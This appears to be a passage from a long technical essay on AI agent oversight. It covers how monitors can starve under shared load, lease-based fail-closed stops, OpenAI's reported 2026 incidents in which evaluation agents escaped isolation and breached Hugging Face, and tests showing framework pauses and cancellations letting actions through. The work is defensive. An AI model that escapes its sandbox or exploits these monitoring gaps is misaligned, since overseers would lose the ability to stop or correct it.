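Developers have begun to adapt operating-system schedulers to agents. AgentRM, by Jianshu She, sorts work into three queues: messages from users, tasks from subagents, and background work such as logging and periodic jobs. It serves the queues in that order but periodically promotes tasks that have waited a long time. Every 5 seconds it checks for turns that have hung for more than 30 seconds. It retries them and, if that fails, ends them to free their slots. The shop's log-reading monitor would probably go in the lowest-priority queue unless someone moved it.

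The paper's abstract reports that AgentRM cut the 95th-percentile delay (the delay that only the slowest 5% of turns exceed) by 86% and raised throughput by 168%. These figures match a simulation of 63 turns in which 30% hung. Under heavier load, with 280 turns and 10 agents, the results were much weaker:

| Heavy load, 280 turns | First come, first served | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile delay | 640 seconds | 323 seconds |
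| Turns delayed by more than 30 seconds | 277 | 269 |
| Turns counted as starved | 274 | 0 |
| Hung turns that held a slot too long | 29 | 7 |

AgentRM eliminated starvation by its own measure, but nearly every turn was still late, so a monitor with a 15-second deadline would have gained little. The simulation also assumes that retrying a hung turn works half the time, so a real system whose hung turns never recover would do worse.

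Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind, a program that sits between agents and the model provider. It limits simultaneous calls, tracks rate limits, sets token budgets, orders requests by priority and retries failed calls. In simulations with 10 or more agents, 72% to 100% of agents failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% failed with it. The comparison overstates HiveMind's benefit, because the simulated agents without it gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. Retrying was the most important part. In a test with 11 agents, 81.8% still failed when HiveMind only limited simultaneous calls.

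HiveMind's "circuit breaker" could block a monitor's requests because of failures caused by the agents, even if the monitor had the highest priority. If at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, the breaker rejects every request for 10 seconds and then lets one through as a test. If that request fails, the breaker rejects everything again. The token budgets carry a similar risk, since HiveMind stops any agent that has used up its allowance. The shop would have to exempt the monitor from both.

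### Remedies and their costs

The surest remedy is to reserve capacity that the agents can't use. A monitor with its own GPU would finish each check in 0.2 seconds, but with one check every 2 seconds, the GPU would be idle 90% of the time. The shop could let the agents use the idle time, but a check might then have to wait for the longest batch they run on it, much as it does at top priority on a shared GPU. For a deadline of 15 seconds, cutting the wait from 1.7 seconds to 0.2 is hardly worth a second GPU. The stronger reason to buy one is that the agents couldn't slow down the monitor's processing or fill its memory.

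Software can also reserve part of a shared system's capacity. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *HeraSys* that serving requests in order of arrival lets long tasks delay short ones, while serving the shortest first can starve the long ones. Their system sets aside a minimum share of capacity for long tasks. A monitor that reads long logs would benefit, but long agent tasks could use up the same share, so the shop should reserve capacity specifically for the monitor.

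Separate quotas do the same for rate limits and token budgets. If the provider allows 60 requests a minute, the shop could reserve 6 for the monitor, which would cut the agents' maximum from 60 to 54. A separate API key for the monitor may not reserve those requests, because the provider may apply one limit to the whole account. The shop's own software would then have to enforce the agents' limit.

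Giving the monitor priority requires no idle capacity, but every queue on the monitor's path has to process its requests first. The agents wait instead, which is usually acceptable if the monitor needs a tenth of the GPU.

Ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits, prevents starvation without giving the monitor special treatment. But it doesn't put a fixed limit on the monitor's wait if the system is overloaded, because the agents' requests age too. With three agent streams, the GPU's backlog grows by 0.2 seconds of work every second. After an hour, 12 minutes of older work is waiting, and all of it runs before a new check.

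Only limiting the agents' requests or adding capacity ends the overload. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) derives a condition that a system for serving language models must meet to keep delays from growing without limit, whatever its scheduling policy. Priority can still protect a small monitor, but the agents' backlog keeps growing. If the shop rejects the third stream, even a monitor that ranks below the other two gets its 8.9-second bound back, but refunds are refused or postponed. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose a scheduler that gives agents limited slices of model time and can slow or suspend them, though they have not measured how well it works.

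The shop's best combination is top priority for the monitor, a limit on batch length, and a rate limit that covers all agents and their subagents. This combination costs little and keeps each check under 2 seconds. If the shop depends on an outside provider, the nearest substitute is a separate quota for the monitor, but that limits only how often the provider rejects the monitor's requests, not how long it takes to answer them.

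### Signs that a monitor is starving

The clearest warning is the age of the oldest request in the monitor's queue. Average delay can hide the problem because the monitor makes only a few requests, while the agents make thousands. The age rises and then falls after a brief burst, but it keeps rising during an overload. If the three agent streams shared a first-come-first-served queue, the age would rise by about 10 seconds a minute, so an operator would have time to act before it passed a 30-second limit.

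Rate-limit errors on the monitor's own calls are another sign, but software such as HiveMind can hide them by retrying failed calls without reporting the errors to the caller. The only effect visible to the caller is a slower answer. The shop should therefore record how many tries each check took, as well as whether it succeeded.

Skipped checks are easy to miss if the monitor reports only what it finds. Numbering the log entries makes it possible to measure how far behind the monitor is. If the newest entry is 9,000 and the monitor has checked everything up to 4,017, it is 4,983 entries behind, even if every completed check found nothing wrong. The program that compares these numbers should not share a queue with the monitor, or it will starve whenever the monitor does.

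## Make silence lead to a stop

A monitor with top priority and reserved capacity still has to reach the agents. If they run on other machines, its stop command crosses a network that may delay or lose it.

Suppose the monitor sends agent A a stop command, asks for a confirmation and gets none. A may have crashed before reading the command. It may have stopped, with its confirmation still on the way. Or the command may still be on the way while A sends out more refunds. In an asynchronous model, the monitor can't tell these cases apart however long it waits, because a live agent's answer could always arrive later. Similarly, if the agents hear nothing from the monitor for an hour, it may have found nothing wrong, it may have crashed, or its stop command may be delayed.

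### What the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem rules out

The best-known theorem about this uncertainty concerns consensus, in which several processes have to agree on one value. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1 and may later decide on 0 or 1, and it can't change its decision. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that in an asynchronous system of two or more processes, no deterministic protocol can guarantee all of the following:

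- **Agreement:** no two processes decide on different values.
- **Non-triviality:** some runs lead to the decision 0 and others to 1.
- **Termination:** some process decides in every run in which at most one process crashes, the others keep taking steps, and every message to them eventually arrives.

The proof concerns when the outcome becomes settled. Lynch and Sastry call a finite execution univalent if all its fair continuations lead to the same decision, and bivalent if some lead to 0 and others to 1.

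The first part of the proof shows that at least one starting position is bivalent. Suppose they were all univalent. Some would lead to 0 and others to 1, and changing one process's starting value at a time could turn a position of the first kind into one of the second. At some step, changing a single process's value would flip the outcome. But if that process crashed at once, the others would never learn its value, so they would have to decide the same way in both cases.

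The second part shows that the scheduler can keep the outcome open. From any bivalent position, it can let any waiting step happen, perhaps after some others, and still end in a bivalent position. It can work through the waiting steps in order to produce an infinite run in which every process gets its turns and every message arrives, but no process ever decides. Weak fairness does not exclude this run. No process crashes, but the protocol gets stuck because it has to allow for a possible crash.

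A stop order from a single monitor doesn't require consensus, because each agent can halt when it receives the order, whatever the others do. If every message eventually arrives and every agent halts on receiving the order, all the agents eventually halt, even in an asynchronous system. A vendor therefore can't use the theorem to excuse the failure of an ordinary stop command.

The theorem does apply if three monitors must choose irrevocably between "stop" and "carry on", or elect one of themselves as the only source of stop orders. The shop can avoid the first problem by never requiring a final decision to carry on. Each agent could keep working until it has received alarms from two of the three monitors, then halt. If one monitor crashes, the other two can still stop the agents.

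The theorem proves that an undecided run exists, but it doesn't establish how often one happens, so agreement can still be likely in practice. In a protocol that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, processes flip coins and reach a decision with probability 1, as long as most of them keep working.

### Partial synchrony and failure detectors

Researchers got around the theorem by adding assumptions. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer introduced partial synchrony, which assumes limits on message delays and on how much faster one process can run than another. Either the limits always hold but the designer doesn't know them, or the designer knows them but they hold only from some unknown moment on. In both versions, processes that may crash can reach consensus if more than half of them keep working. They never make conflicting decisions, even before the limits hold, but they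 may not reach a decision until then.

This is a weak basis for a stop with a deadline. A vendor could promise that agents halt within 15 seconds of the network settling, but nobody knows when the network will settle. If it is unreliable for an hour, the agents may run for an hour without the vendor breaking its promise.

In a 1996 paper, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg kept the asynchronous model but gave each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector may be wrong, but consensus is still possible if every detector eventually suspects every crashed process permanently, and if there is at least one working process that all the detectors eventually stop suspecting. Again, more than half of the processes have to keep working.

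Lynch and Sastry show why such hints are enough. With a sufficiently strong detector, the step that settles the outcome always happens at a process that never crashes, so the others can't be left waiting for a crashed one. They also prove that Ω, a detector that eventually gives every process the name of the same working process, is a weakest detector for consensus, meaning that any detector in their framework that is strong enough for consensus provides enough information to work out Ω's output.

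Engineers usually build a detector from heartbeats, short messages that each process sends at regular intervals. If a heartbeat is late, the detector suspects that the sender has failed. If the sender turns out to be alive, the detector waits longer in future. Under partial synchrony, the detector's waiting time eventually exceeds the real delay, so the false suspicions stop.

This adjustment is dangerous if agents use such a detector to check whether their monitor is still running, because each false suspicion lengthens the time they could run without a monitor. The shop needs a fixed waiting time, even though it will cause some false suspicions.

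A heartbeat also shows only that the code sending it is running. One thread of the monitor could keep sending heartbeats on time while another, which checks the refunds, waits forever for the database lock. The shop should therefore accept only a completed check as evidence that the monitor is working.

### Where the asynchronous model misleads

The asynchronous model can make stopping a system look harder than it is. Processes in the model can't measure time, so it allows infinite delays that real machines can cut short. Most computers have a clock, and many have a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets the machine unless its software restarts a countdown in time. So a theorem about systems without clocks doesn't show that a design with a watchdog will fail.

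The model can also make a stop look easier than it is. It allows any finite delay, and many versions treat an action as a single step. In Lynch and Sastry's model, a stop order arrives either before or after a refund. A real refund might take 20 seconds, and the order could arrive when the payment provider has received the request but not yet moved the money. Crashes are also simpler in these models, where a crashed process usually never takes another step. A real agent that has been silent for an hour may be on a suspended virtual machine and continue issuing refunds when the machine resumes.

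The list of processes is often fixed as well. Lynch and Sastry assume a fixed, finite set of locations, so a proof in their model covers only the agents on the engineer's list. OpenAI had trouble compiling such a list in July 2026, after agents in its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models mainly responsible. They later found another saved version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

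### Letting permission run out

Railway engineers addressed a similar problem in the nineteenth century with the automatic air brake. Pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. If the pipe breaks or a carriage comes loose, the pressure falls and the brakes go on without anyone sending a signal.

Software can do the same with a lease, a permission that expires unless renewed. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. If a server could not reach one of these computers, it could wait for the lease to expire instead of waiting indefinitely for a reply.

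The shop could use leases as follows:

1. The monitor reads the log and checks the new entries. If it finds nothing wrong, it issues the agents a lease for 30 seconds.
2. A program that the agents can't control carries out their actions, and performs one only under a valid lease.
3. If no new lease arrives in time, this program refuses every further action.

The monitor stops the agents by issuing no more leases. The stop doesn't depend on a message arriving, so it works even if the network is down or the monitor crashes or starves. "No refund goes out without a lease" is a safety property and holds even if the scheduler never runs the monitor again, whereas "the monitor eventually checks the refunds" is a liveness property that depends on a fair scheduler.

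How soon the effects end depends on where the program checks the lease. Suppose the monitor issues its last lease at second 0, the clocks differ by up to 0.3 seconds, and an action takes up to 20 seconds. The program may then accept the lease until second 30.3.

| When the program checks the lease | Latest possible effect after the final renewal |
|---|---|
| When the action starts | 30 + 0.3 + 20 = 50.3 seconds |
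| At the commit point | 30 + 0.3 = 30.3 seconds |

The commit point is the moment after which a tool can no longer withdraw the outside effect of its action. For a refund, this might be when the payment provider accepts the transfer. The lower figure assumes nothing delays the program between the check and the commit. If the operating system suspends it in between, the refund could go out minutes late, so the check and the commit should be one indivisible step.

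If the shop can't check at the commit point, it can refuse to start an action unless the lease has at least 20 seconds left. The last effect then also comes by second 30.3, but only if no action takes longer than 20 seconds.

The program should start a lease's 30-second countdown when it requests the lease, which is always before the monitor grants it. If the countdown started when the lease arrived, a lease that spent five minutes in the network would be valid until five and a half minutes after the monitor issued it. With the countdown starting at the request, the program's clock and the monitor's clock don't have to show the same time, only run at nearly the same speed. A clock that runs 1% slow takes about 30.3 seconds to count 30, and ordinary computer clocks are far more accurate than that.

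The program also needs a clock that nobody can set back during the countdown and that keeps counting while the machine sleeps. On Linux, CLOCK_BOOTTIME meets both requirements. CLOCK_MONOTONIC can't be set back either, but it pauses during sleep, so a laptop could wake after an hour with 20 seconds left on its lease.

The shop can shorten the delay by counting each lease from when the monitor reads the log. Suppose a check takes up to 8.9 seconds, as in the earlier example with two streams of agent requests, and a bad write lands just after the monitor has read the log. If the lease ran from the end of that check, agents could act for up to 39.2 seconds after the bad write, even if the next check caught it. Counting from the reading would cut that to 30.3 seconds.

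The monitor should still send a stop command as soon as it finds a problem, since the command will usually arrive well before the lease expires. If the command doesn't arrive in time, the lease limits the damage.

### The price of a failed monitor

Under this design, a failed monitor halts useful work, and occasional lost messages can too. Suppose the monitor issues a lease every 9 seconds, so an agent must halt if three in a row fail to arrive. If each lease has an independent 1% chance of failing to arrive, an agent halts by mistake about once in 105 days, and 50 agents together have about one false halt every two days. With a lease every 5 seconds, an agent halts only after five failures in a row, and the 50 agents together have about one false halt in 32 years.

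That figure is far too optimistic for a real system, because failures are rarely independent. A crashed monitor misses every renewal until someone or something restarts it. If such crashes leave the shop without a valid lease 0.1% of the time, it loses about 43 minutes of work a month.

Additional monitors can reduce this loss, but they may make stopping harder. Suppose each monitor is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, and ignore the short period when old leases remain valid.

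| An agent may act with leases from | Time halted because of failed monitors | What a stop requires |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two monitors | 1.99% | One monitor withholds its lease |
| Any two of three monitors | 0.03% | Two monitors withhold their leases |
| Either of two monitors | 0.01% | Both monitors withhold their leases |

The last option keeps the shop open longest, but it can bring back the problem leases were meant to solve. If only one monitor notices the bad refunds, it has to tell the other to stop issuing leases, and that message can get lost. Requiring leases from two out of three monitors is a reasonable compromise if each monitor does the full check itself. If a single missed refund could be disastrous, the shop should require both leases and accept the extra downtime.

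### Fail-open and fail-closed time-outs

A lease is a fail-closed mechanism, so agents are not allowed to act when the monitor doesn't respond, whereas a fail-open mechanism would let them continue. Designers must choose between the two whenever a program limits how long it waits for a check.

Failing open is especially risky when the monitor shares resources with the agents. A runaway agent can fill the model queue with requests, so checks time out and more of its actions go through unchecked as the overload grows. If the checks fail closed when they time out, the same overload stops the agent, the queue empties and the monitor can catch up. The shop should then restart its agents a few at a time, or they may overload the queue again.

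Failing open makes sense when a delay would do more harm than an unchecked action. The shop might let its agents answer customers' questions without a working monitor, but not send money. Or it could give each agent a small refund allowance for when the monitor is down. If each of the 50 agents could issue up to ten refunds of $20 or less, one failure would cost the shop at most $10,000 in bad refunds. The program that carries out the refunds would have to keep count, and restarting an agent must not renew its allowance.

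Reliable renewals matter for safety as well as revenue, because false halts put pressure on operators to loosen the mechanism. If agents halt every other day for no good reason, someone may eventually extend the lease from 30 seconds to a week, which would make the mechanism almost useless.

### When an abrupt halt is dangerous

Some systems are unsafe to stop suddenly. If the shop's program records a refund but halts before sending the money, the customer goes unpaid. If it sends the money first and halts before recording the refund, another agent may pay the customer again. Stopping a physical machine can be immediately dangerous, as when a driverless car stops in the fast lane or a drone switches off its motors in the air.

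In such systems, an expired lease should trigger a fallback, such as pulling over or landing. The fallback should work without the AI model or the network, since the failure of either may have caused the lease to expire. Where a system cannot safely stop, as with an aircraft in flight or a patient's ventilator, a simpler controller has to take over.

The fallback needs its own time limit. If the shop allows 10 seconds to complete or undo half-finished refunds, the last effect may come at second 40.3 instead of 30.3. The program should permit only a fixed list of clean-up steps during those 10 seconds, because agents that could choose the steps could carry on with ordinary work.

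### OpenAI's monitoring and its 30-minute rule

The Hugging Face incident shows that a fair scheduler cannot help if no one has attached a monitor. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. But they did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which the agents escaped.

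OpenAI later tested its expanded system on a simulation of the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the real incident. The result may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used lessons from the same incident to improve its monitoring.

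Other security tools did raise alerts at the time, but people had to act on them. On 27 June one tool noticed agents scanning the research network. OpenAI's technical report states that responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and that on-call staff advised against stopping it because they considered a stop unnecessary. Another alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the active evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

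OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) set out new rules requiring monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The rules required monitoring of the more capable Astra whenever it used tools.

The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm then begins.

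OpenAI's wording leaves it to people to pause a run, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the run as stopping automatically when staff can't clear the alert in time. The rule is fail-closed in that doubt should lead to a pause, but nothing in it halts the run if nobody answers the page or the team is still undecided after 31 minutes.

OpenAI's technical report describes work on infrastructure that would end an evaluation if paged staff didn't respond within a short time. The company's long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

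The monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of models) that it covers. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. If the system covered a quarter of all inference, it would add 5% to the total computing used for inference. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had previously monitored only what it considered its highest-risk work. The 20% figure is therefore the extra computing needed to monitor more runs, and it doesn't show how much a guaranteed response time would require.

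In a second incident, in September, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to The Tribune, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning until 1 October. The response was much faster than in July, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum response time for future incidents.

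In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with four layers, from simple probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier training runs and internal coding agents skip the probes and go straight to a reviewer model. The reviewer examines their activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

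This timing makes the monitor wait for the agent. If a turn lasts six hours and the agent never needs to summarise, the reviewer may not see what happened until the turn ends. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which would end this dependence on the agent. But a 30-minute gap plus the two half-hour periods in the August rules would still let a harmful run continue for 90 minutes before anyone had to pause it.

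### Authorisation for jobs and chips

OpenAI has since built a faster way to carry out a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code gets an ID from Control Room.
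2. The code sends this ID with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room its ID. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent authorisations, which lets Control Room handle the volume of requests. A cached authorisation works much like a short lease, since the engine can use it for a limited time before it has to check again. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. It could have the engine check with Control Room before every request, but each request would then have to wait for Control Room. If it sent cancellations to the caches instead, an immediate stop would again depend on a message arriving.

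The check is in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes often, while the engine has fewer and more uniform code paths. A bug in a job's own code therefore can't bypass the check. Running a model elsewhere still could, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system.

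Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, the engine refuses all requests until Control Room recovers. The Insider reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI was about to extend it to other research. But this does not cover a failure of the monitor. If Control Room is working but the monitor is starving, no termination request arrives and the job keeps its authorisation. To cover that case, authorisation would have to depend on recently completed checks, as in the shop's design.

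The Insider adds that the model monitoring a frontier training run can itself order a stop through Control Room. OpenAI can therefore stop a run without waiting for a person, although the pause under the August rule still waits for one. Refusing further model output doesn't end a program that an agent has already started.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a similar mechanism for hardware in 2024. Axios describes its "operating licenses", without which an AI chip would not run. Because the check would be in the chip, it could stop models that a company refused to shut down, which Control Room can't do.

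Licence length would involve the same compromise as lease length. If licences lasted 30 days, a chip could keep running for almost a month after the authorities decided not to renew its licence. If they lasted 30 seconds, a brief failure of the licensing service could halt every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals. The chip would also need a clock or counter that its owner couldn't reset.

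CNAS acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need to be hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips included the mechanism. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the licences by buying chips that don't need them.

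## Put the stop where actions take effect

A stop can run on time and still fail to prevent an action that is already past the point where the stop works. For example, OpenAI's Control Room can cut an agent off from its model within 35 seconds, but it can't recall a refund that the agent's payment tool is already sending. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* tests whether agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, have this problem. Most frameworks let an operator pause an agent until a person approves an action, cancel its run, or set a time limit.

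### Four requirements for a stop

Khan turns what operators expect of these controls into four requirements:

1. Approval: no gated action, meaning one the operator wants to control, takes effect between the pause and the person's decision.
2. Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resumption: when a paused run continues, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Cancellation and time-outs: once the program that started the run learns that it has stopped, no further action of that run takes effect.

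Khan counts an action as taking effect only at its commit point. During a pause, a refund tool may therefore spend ten seconds looking up the customer's bank details without violating the first requirement, as long as it doesn't send the payment.

No framework promises all this in a specification. Khan infers the requirements from the controls' names and vendors' descriptions of them. For example, LangChain's *Interrupts*, a manual page for the LangGraph framework, says that approvals "pause graph execution at specific points", which many readers would take to mean that the whole program waits. Some vendors openly offer less. Agno's *Human in the Loop* lists an example in which the agent runs one tool and pauses for another. A framework that fails a requirement may therefore be working as its developers intended, but that doesn't make it safer for an operator who expected a full stop.

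### How actions get past a stop

Suppose one of the shop's agents decides in a single turn to refund a customer $900 and email her that the money is on its way. The shop requires approval for refunds but not for emails.

1. The framework starts both actions together, since neither needs the other's result.
2. The refund reaches the approval pause and waits.
3. The email goes out.
4. The framework finishes the turn and asks the operator for a decision.
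5. The operator rejects the refund, but the customer has already read that it is coming.

A faster operator wouldn't help, because the operator is asked for a decision only after the email has been sent. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the same order in the company's toolkit. A call that needs approval doesn't execute, but the run pauses only at the end of the turn. *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, explains that a pause in LangGraph never cancels a parallel branch. It also warns against putting a check where two branches join, because the check then runs only after both have finished.

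Resuming a run can repeat work. LangGraph divides a program into nodes, and according to LangChain's documentation, a node restarts from its beginning after a pause. Suppose a node charges the customer a $10 return fee and then pauses for an operator to approve the refund. When the operator approves, the node starts again, charges another $10, and continues past the pause to send the refund. The developer can prevent the second charge by putting the pause before the charge.

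Cancelling a run may not stop a tool that has already started. Frameworks often run a slow tool on a separate thread so that it doesn't hold up everything else, and Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside. When the operator cancels, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run has ended, but the thread keeps going and sends the refund. According to another forum discussion, *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, LangGraph saves its progress only between rounds of work, so it runs a cancelled node again when the run resumes. The abandoned thread and the new one could then each send the same refund.

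A time-out can leave the same kind of thread behind. PraisonAI, which makes another framework, documents that when an ordinary tool exceeds its time limit, the software returns an error and abandons the thread. The agent receives only the time-out error, so it may reasonably try again. If both attempts go through, the customer gets two refunds.

### Results in six frameworks

Khan tested for these failures with small programs that used no AI model, so a model's unpredictable choices couldn't affect the results. Each program contained a tool that wrote to a log at its commit point, and Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation.

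| Framework and version | Action beside an approval pause runs during it | Work repeats on resumption | Cancelled tool finishes anyway | Action lands after a reported time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
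| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No such pause | Not tested | Yes | No, but the error comes late |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause that an action could bypass. Its time-out reports an error only after the action has taken effect, and the caller waits past the deadline until then. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program.

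Some of these failures are avoidable, since some frameworks already avoid them. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it. OpenAI's kit doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a tool that it can't interrupt. Khan tested tools written as coroutines, which regularly hand control back to the event loop, in three Python frameworks, and they stopped cleanly when cancelled. In LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, the equivalent tool kept running. Whether the stop button works can therefore depend on how a programmer wrote one tool, and the operator can't see that.

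Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows to find out when LangGraph lets an action through. LangGraph works in rounds. All nodes that are ready run in parallel, and the next round starts when they finish. Each workflow had three to eight nodes, with one approval pause and one to three actions placed at random.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the pause, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
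| Parallel to the pause, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the pause on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph finishes the round in which the pause occurs and then starts nothing new. The shop could therefore protect its customer by scheduling the email after the approval instead of in the same round. The experiment covers only LangGraph, and the other frameworks schedule work differently, so they may not stop at the same point.

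### How often models trigger the failure

An action can run despite a pause only if it is requested at the same time as the paused action. To see how often models make such simultaneous requests, Khan gave five of them ten tasks, with 100 runs of each. Every task offered one consequential tool and two that only looked things up. GPT-4o requested the consequential tool together with a lookup in 14% of the usable runs in which it requested that tool at all. The share was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4-flash.

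Khan then took three tasks that tended to produce the combination and connected live models to a LangGraph program:

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model requested the combination, the action took effect before the decision. GPT-4o produced similar numbers in LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300), so the result doesn't come from one framework's scheduler.

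The result depends on how Khan built the test program, which had the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the pause had come directly before the action on the same branch, the action would have waited and only a harmless lookup would have run. The 215 cases therefore show how often these models' requests would defeat a pause placed on a different branch from the action it is meant to control. In none of them did a framework carry out an action that a developer had marked for approval. A developer who attaches the approval to the refund avoids that mistake, but still has the problem of the email.

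The combination Khan had tested, a lookup and a consequential action in the same turn, didn't occur on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude working through τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service that other researchers wrote. Of the 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those also included a lookup. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action, and Claude never did.

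Those habits depend on the task. On five tasks that called for two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose these tasks because they needed two actions, so the figure isn't an average across tasks in general. But such tasks are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions to 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. The shop's refund and email are also two separate actions.

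Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 relevant reports. Six were about repeated work, two about cancellation, and five about parallel pauses that the framework handled wrongly. No user reported that an action had taken effect while someone was still deciding. Users might not notice if this happened, but the search found no evidence of it outside Khan's tests.

The study has other limits. The tools returned canned results, and the conversations were short. GPT-4o, which accounts for 62% of the 215 cases, dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often. Khan checked more than one release only for LangGraph, and an update to any of the frameworks could change its result in the table. These limits matter more for deciding what to fix first than for judging whether there is a guarantee, because a guarantee fails if the framework allows even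 one run in which the action gets through.

### Checks that race the agent

Automatic checks that run alongside the agent, as OpenAI's input guardrails do by default, can lose the same race. Suppose a check takes 2 seconds, the model needs 1 second to choose an action, and a refund takes half a second:

| Second | Agent | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the customer's message to the model | Starts reading the message |
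| 1 | Calls the refund tool | Still running |
| 1.5 | The payment provider accepts the refund | Still running |
| 2 | The run halts with an error | Raises the alarm |

The alarm is still useful because it halts the run, so the agent takes no further actions, uses no more model time and sends no reply. But it can't bring back the money. A faster check would more often finish before the money goes out, but not when its own model call is slow.

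Making the agent wait for the check removes this race but adds 2 seconds to each request. Even then, an input check covers only the customer's message and runs before the agent has chosen an action. An agent could still respond to a harmless question, such as "Where is my parcel?", with a mistaken refund. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect, where it can examine the amount and the recipient before the tool runs. However, according to a newer version of OpenAI's manual, checks attached to tools skip handoffs, in which one agent passes a conversation to another.

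In LangGraph, a parallel check can cancel the agent's branch by raising an exception, according to *Interrupt parallel branch execution*. The cancellation stops the model's output, but a tool already running on its own thread would keep running, as happened in Khan's cancellation tests.

The shop also has to decide what happens when the check breaks. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if a review times out or becomes unavailable. But by default, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library lets the work continue if a check can't run, for example because someone misspelled the name of its model, and reports that the check found nothing wrong. Developers have to turn on a strict mode to get an error instead.

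### What Temporal fixes

To recover interrupted work, engineers often use a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can resume where it left off after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine of this type.

| Test | Result in Temporal |
|---|---|
| Work repeats on resumption | No: a completed action ran once, even after Khan shut down the worker and had a new one replay the run's whole history |
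| Action beside an approval pause | Ran during the pause |
| Cancelled tool | Stopped if it regularly reported its progress to Temporal; otherwise finished anyway |
| Action after a reported time-out | Landed |

Moving to Temporal would spare the shop's customers the second $10 fee, but the email would still go out too early. Khan doesn't count the early email as a broken promise, because nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests it would be prevented. Khan turned off Temporal's automatic retries for the tests. With them on, a refund that went through after its time-out could be sent again unless the payment provider recognised the repeat.

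### Serialise, leak or admit

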